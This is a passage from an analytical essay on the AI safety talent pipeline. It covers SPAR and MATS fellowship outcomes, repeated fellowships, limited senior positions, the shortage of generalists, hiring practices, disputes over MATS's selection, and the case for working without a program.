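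The adjustment assumes that the mentor's decision matters only through participation in SPAR. If rejection discourages people from applying elsewhere, the study will overstate SPAR's benefit. The last person accepted will also be slightly better, on average, than the first person rejected. Mentors could avoid this difference by drawing lots when they can't choose between two people for the last place.

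The result would apply to people near SPAR's cutoff. Several commenters on the audit objected that a program's value may come mostly from its few best participants, whom a near-miss study leaves out. This objection matters more to a funder deciding whether SPAR should exist than to an applicant unsure of getting in.

Some of the data may soon be easier to collect. Kairos is piloting Talent Commons, a shared database of program participants and job applicants, and hopes it will eventually help track what programs achieve. But people can opt out, and applicants SPAR rejected may have less reason to stay in.

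## Do repeated programs delay useful work or reward the wrong signals?

Even if a SPAR project improves a person's chance of getting into MATS, it could be a poor use of time if they then drift from one fellowship to the next, if there is no job afterwards, or if they could have been helping an existing project instead. Critics have raised all of these worries, and some also think selective programs and employers choose the wrong people.

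### People who do more than one fellowship

Of the 647 people in Clay's dataset, 72 (11.1%) had done another fellowship after the one Clay was studying. In *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, Clay writes that this "doesn't feel enormously efficient", because all nine fellowships are supposed to be close to a job already. The rate differs a lot between the five largest programs:

| Fellowship | Alumni | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
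|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |

One commenter didn't see repeated fellowships as a problem, because a fellowship gives someone money and a mentor while they change careers, and it would be normal for some people to need three months of that and others six. Another commenter, a former applicant, thought that MATS and GovAI (a governance program) were for more senior people than ERA, Pivotal and Talos. The figures fit this, since only 8% of MATS and GovAI alumni did a later fellowship, compared with 18% of alumni of the other three. Some of the repetition is therefore probably people moving up to more senior programs.

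Long series of fellowships are rare in this data. Clay found 80 people with an earlier fellowship and 72 with a later one, but only 139 with either, so 13 people (2%) had both. The true figure is higher, because many alumni leave programs off LinkedIn and some were still in their fellowship at the time of the search. But it would have to be several times higher for this path to look common.

Employers may also be one reason people do a second fellowship. For a report by MATS, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Organizations told him that a three-month project is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who does well under close supervision. A second fellowship gives employers more time to judge this, but it is an expensive way to do so. Some organizations preferred four-week work trials, which would let them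 assess four or five times as many people but produce less research.

### Too few places further up

*AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* (Topaz, agucova and Bates, April 2026) estimated that research fellowships would train 2,000–2,500 people in 2026. The estimate comes from a separate projection, which extrapolated from data through late 2024 and used both public information and private information that outsiders can't check.

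The projection's "fellows" also include people in part-time programs. Its 20 programs include MATS and Astra, but also SPAR, AISC and MARS, whose participants are mostly part-time and unpaid. In the comments on his post *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd of MATS put one SPAR round at about 300 people. Two rounds of that size would make up about a quarter of the total. Someone who does SPAR and MATS in the same year presumably counts twice. The number of people finishing a full-time fellowship and looking for a job is therefore well below 2,000.

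It may still be more than the field can employ. Teichman's interviewees described a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise others. Each can mentor only a few juniors before supervision suffers, so organizations hire people who need little guidance, even when they have money for more staff. Some larger organizations could have supervised more people but couldn't get approval for the positions.

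If all 2,203 applicants for MATS's Summer 2026 round had first completed a SPAR project, MATS would have had a stronger pool but still made about 126 offers. A project can move one applicant ahead of another, but if everyone does one, the average applicant's chance stays the same and everyone has spent another 200 hours or so. The field still gains if the projects are useful in themselves or help MATS choose better applicants.

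Preparation could create places indirectly, though this takes years. A mentor may be able to take four fellows who already know how to run experiments instead of two who don't, and some participants go on to mentor others, as MATS alumni already do at SPAR.

Organizers who want to train more people also argue that some trainees will create jobs. Kidd thinks the field gives founders too little status and needs them to grow 10 to 100 times larger in eight years. He acknowledges a conflict of interest, since he helped build such an organization. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, he responds to the worry that growth will bring in weaker people by arguing that "second-stage programs like ARENA and MATS" can keep their standards high. He expects a larger field to do more good even if the average researcher is worse.

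This is a good argument for founders, but it supports training more junior researchers only if some of them become founders. One commenter on the post thought starting a research organization usually takes experience in the field and that encouraging junior people to try was a mistake. Another had helped with recruiting workshops for MIRI, an AI safety research institute, between 2018 and 2020. This commenter's clearest effect on any participant was leading one to leave a job outside machine learning to help OpenAI build more capable AI.

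MATS has moved to three rounds a year to expand capacity, and in autumn 2026 it added a track for founders and people who build up the field. According to Kidd, it accepted 27% of mentor applicants for its Winter 2026 round, down from 100% in Summer 2022. It therefore seems to be short of mentors it considers good enough, or of money to pay for more fellows, rather than of people willing to mentor.

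Supervisors may also be available outside AI safety organizations. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, calls safety research a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments.

Topaz and colleagues think the worst shortage is of generalists, such as program managers, chiefs of staff and founders. Based on their own hiring and what other organizations told them, they report that research jobs attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other jobs often attract hundreds of applications but only zero to five from people who meet the core requirements. They count about seven fellowships for this kind of work, with around 300 fellows a year. They see smaller returns from additional researchers, especially outside the top 10%.

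Their post announced a new program for generalists, the Generator Residency, so they had a reason to stress the shortage. But Kairos, one of the program's two organizers, also runs SPAR, which mostly trains researchers, so it had no obvious reason to play down the need for researchers. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* reports that the first round had 27 residents. The organizers hope that most of those looking for jobs will find one within a year, but it is too early to know whether they will. For someone who would rather run a program than do research, SPAR followed by MATS could be a longer route to a job that is easier to get directly.

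### Familiar names and vocabulary

The people with the most management experience often come from outside AI safety, and they have trouble getting in. A 2026 follow-up to *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* drew on interviews with 18 professionals trying to enter the field, who averaged 15 years' experience, and seven people who lead organizations or work on recruitment.

Five people involved in hiring described questions that were meant to test applicants' values but mostly tested their familiarity with the community. They asked which events and programs applicants had attended, or listened for the right vocabulary. Another interviewee had been told to screen for taste, judgment and a distinctive online presence, none of which had an agreed definition. Three organizations said they found it hard to interpret credentials from other fields.

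This can take outsiders a lot of time. One went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team, including two work tests that took eight hours in total. Another, with ten years in product management, heard that the way to stand out was to build something, but nobody could say what to build. Seven of the professionals eventually felt they couldn't keep trying.

The interviewers found most of these people through responses to their first article, which probably attracted people with complaints. They also didn't separate people who had found work from those still looking. Some outsiders may be worse candidates than they appear. One organization found that applicants with impressive operations résumés did surprisingly badly in work trials.

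The disagreement is largely about how long it takes to learn the field. Several participants in the first round of interviews thought that a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks, but that professional judgment takes years to develop. In response to a similar claim, one of the people behind the Generator Residency said that learning enough can take months and that people often fail. At a small organization, a program manager makes strategic decisions every week, and newcomers tend to start with the wrong priorities. Both sides rely on their own experience. A work test on a realistic decision would show whether a candidate knows enough, and would be fairer than asking which events they had attended.

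If employers do screen this way, listing SPAR or AISC on a résumé could help someone get an interview even if the project taught them little. That would be a good reason for an experienced manager to join one, especially since participants in both can keep their jobs. Such a listing probably matters less at MATS, where the number of types of AI safety activity applicants ticked barely predicted whether a stream would rank them.

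### The argument over MATS's selection

Some critics of MATS have nearly the opposite complaint, that it puts too little weight on whether people understand the risks of AI. The argument began in the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, after Kidd wrote that the bar at MATS had risen with every round for four years. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, the organization behind LessWrong, replied that the quality of the median participant had obviously gone down. He wrote that by the end of a recent round, half the participants "couldn't really tell you why AI might be an existential risk", meaning a threat to humanity's survival.

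Kidd answered that mentors' ratings, coding scores and job placements had improved, and that the acceptance rate had fallen sharply. He thought, from his own experience, that Habryka's claim about half the participants was wrong.

Habryka didn't count the acceptance rate as evidence. He worried that as a program becomes more prestigious, more people learn to look like what it wants, which would lower the acceptance rate. He also suspected that ratings had risen because more mentors now wanted machine-learning skill and little else, and he thought well-paid jobs at AI companies were pulling the program in that direction.

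Kidd largely agreed about the mentors. He said more of them do care mainly about doing research, which he considers a good thing. He added that the technical mentors Habryka rates highly also seem to select for research ability and expect people to learn strategy on the job. Habryka agreed that people can often learn strategy that way, but was pessimistic about recruiting people who don't already seem to care much about the risk.

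Both think MATS has shifted toward people who are good at running experiments, but they disagree about whether such people will do useful safety work without a strong view of their own about the danger. The answer depends partly on where these people end up working. Replying to a comment on *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, Clay roughly estimated that 4.5% of the fellows, or about 30 people, were at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. That share is small, but it covers nine fellowships and doesn't show what the other fellows will do later.

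Someone who attended both the fourth and eighth rounds of MATS partly supported each side. They said a few people in the eighth seemed never to have thought about existential risk, but most were very concerned about it. They guessed that quality had slipped slightly, though the fourth round had more very incompetent people as well as more very impressive ones. Another commenter suggested that if a few exceptional people have most of the impact, the early rounds could have achieved more even if their average participant was weaker, but admitted that this was mostly armchair reasoning.

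MATS's records for Summer 2026 give mixed evidence on this question. The application score in the empirical track depended mostly on research and technical skill, but streams were also much more likely to rank applicants whose ordering of AI risks was close to MATS's reference answer. Knowledge of the risks, or something correlated with it, seems more common among the people MATS's mentors want. Measuring whether those people care about the risks is much harder.

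A commenter named Jeremy made a different accusation, that MATS had dropped almost all its mentors who worked on the real problems in technical alignment. Kidd replied that this referred to two people, that both did important research, and that a committee including experts in their field had advised on the decision. Jeremy confirmed that Kidd had identified the right people. He called MATS the most impressively well-run organization he had encountered, but still thought Kidd shouldn't defer to committees about which research matters.

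One MATS mentor argued that fellows now have a strong reason to choose a project they can finish and show to an employer, even when their mentor would like them to spend the time thinking. The same problem affects the easier programs. As an intern in 2017, this mentor spent three months mostly thinking about AI safety. That produced some blog posts and nothing that would impress a selector, but it probably led to deeper thinking later. For a recent round, the mentor therefore chose people who seemed happy to go without a visible result.

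The pressure is probably worse at SPAR, where participants have the same three months but work part-time, and many hope to use the result in their next application. A replication or a small evaluation suits that schedule much better than trying to develop a new way of thinking about alignment.

### Working without a program

The LessWrong post *Stop Applying And Get To Work* challenges the usual advice most directly. Its author began looking for AI safety work in March 2025 and spent about seven months mainly applying for jobs and fellowships. The author now recommends that people stop applying if they expect very powerful AI soon, have struggled to get a position, can motivate themselves, and have enough money to fall back on.

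Such a person should choose the danger they most want to reduce, pick one to three promising ways to reduce it, find out who is already working on them, and write to those people with a specific offer of help. The author assumes that a good volunteer is more likely to get a job or funding than a stranger who applies. In one case, plex, a contributor to the post, handed an organization that runs the resources on aisafety.com to a volunteer who had been helping competently. But nobody has counted the volunteers who didn't get a job or funding.

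Several commenters thought the financial condition needed more emphasis. One recommended having enough savings for at least six months, and preferably a year, beyond what a person plans to use. The same commenter advised against doing this as a first job, because people just out of college usually still need to learn how to work, and having a boss for at least six months helps. Another had seen people with families to support pressured to quit jobs or degrees. The author had support that most people don't have, from the EA Hotel, which offers free or cheap food and accommodation.

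Others pointed out that most people can find four to eight hours a week alongside a job. Following the advice in that time is similar to joining AISC, which takes ten hours a week, but without the team and project lead that AISC supplies. Writing to a researcher directly avoids the application process, but most such messages get no useful reply.

Time spent on applications isn't all wasted, either. One commenter became a better writer through work tests and received helpful feedback, though another noted that this only helps people who get past the first round. One applicant's 60 hours of applications in 2025 led to three offers. For someone who has spent as long and received only form rejections, doing a small piece of work for an organization that needs it looks much better than applying again.

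The main argument for waiting is that career capital, meaning skills, contacts and a reputation, makes later work more valuable. How much more it has to be worth depends on how much time is left. Suppose a person's work can make a difference for the next T years, and they spend d of those years on programs that produce nothing useful. To break even, the programs must make the remaining work better by a factor of

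d / (T − d)

To make up for the time it takes, a year of programs has to improve later work by about 11% if there are ten years left, or by 50% if there are three. A single full-time three-month program has to improve it by less than 3% with ten years left and about 9% with three. So expecting powerful AI soon is a good reason not to do program after program, but a fairly weak reason to skip the first one. The formula overstates the improvement needed from research programs, since their projects may be useful, and overstates it even more for SPAR and AISC, which people can do in their spare time.

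It also assumes that the same opportunities will exist later. The organizations in the MATS interviews expected that within two to five years, as AI takes over more technical work, they would need fewer junior people to carry it out and more people with good judgment about what to work on. A newcomer who spends two years in programs could find fewer junior jobs afterward. But good mentors also teach judgment, so the same forecast makes time with a strong mentor more valuable.

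Working without a program is most plausible for someone with savings, a skill that an organization needs, and several rejections. Building career capital first makes more sense for recent graduates, people who support a family, and those who expect to have a decade or more. It also makes more sense in policy, where one commenter warned that people without contacts or credentials will struggle to start lobbying and can do harm by trying. The author agreed that this was a real risk, but thought newcomers could still do small, safe jobs, such as fixing mistakes on an organization's website.
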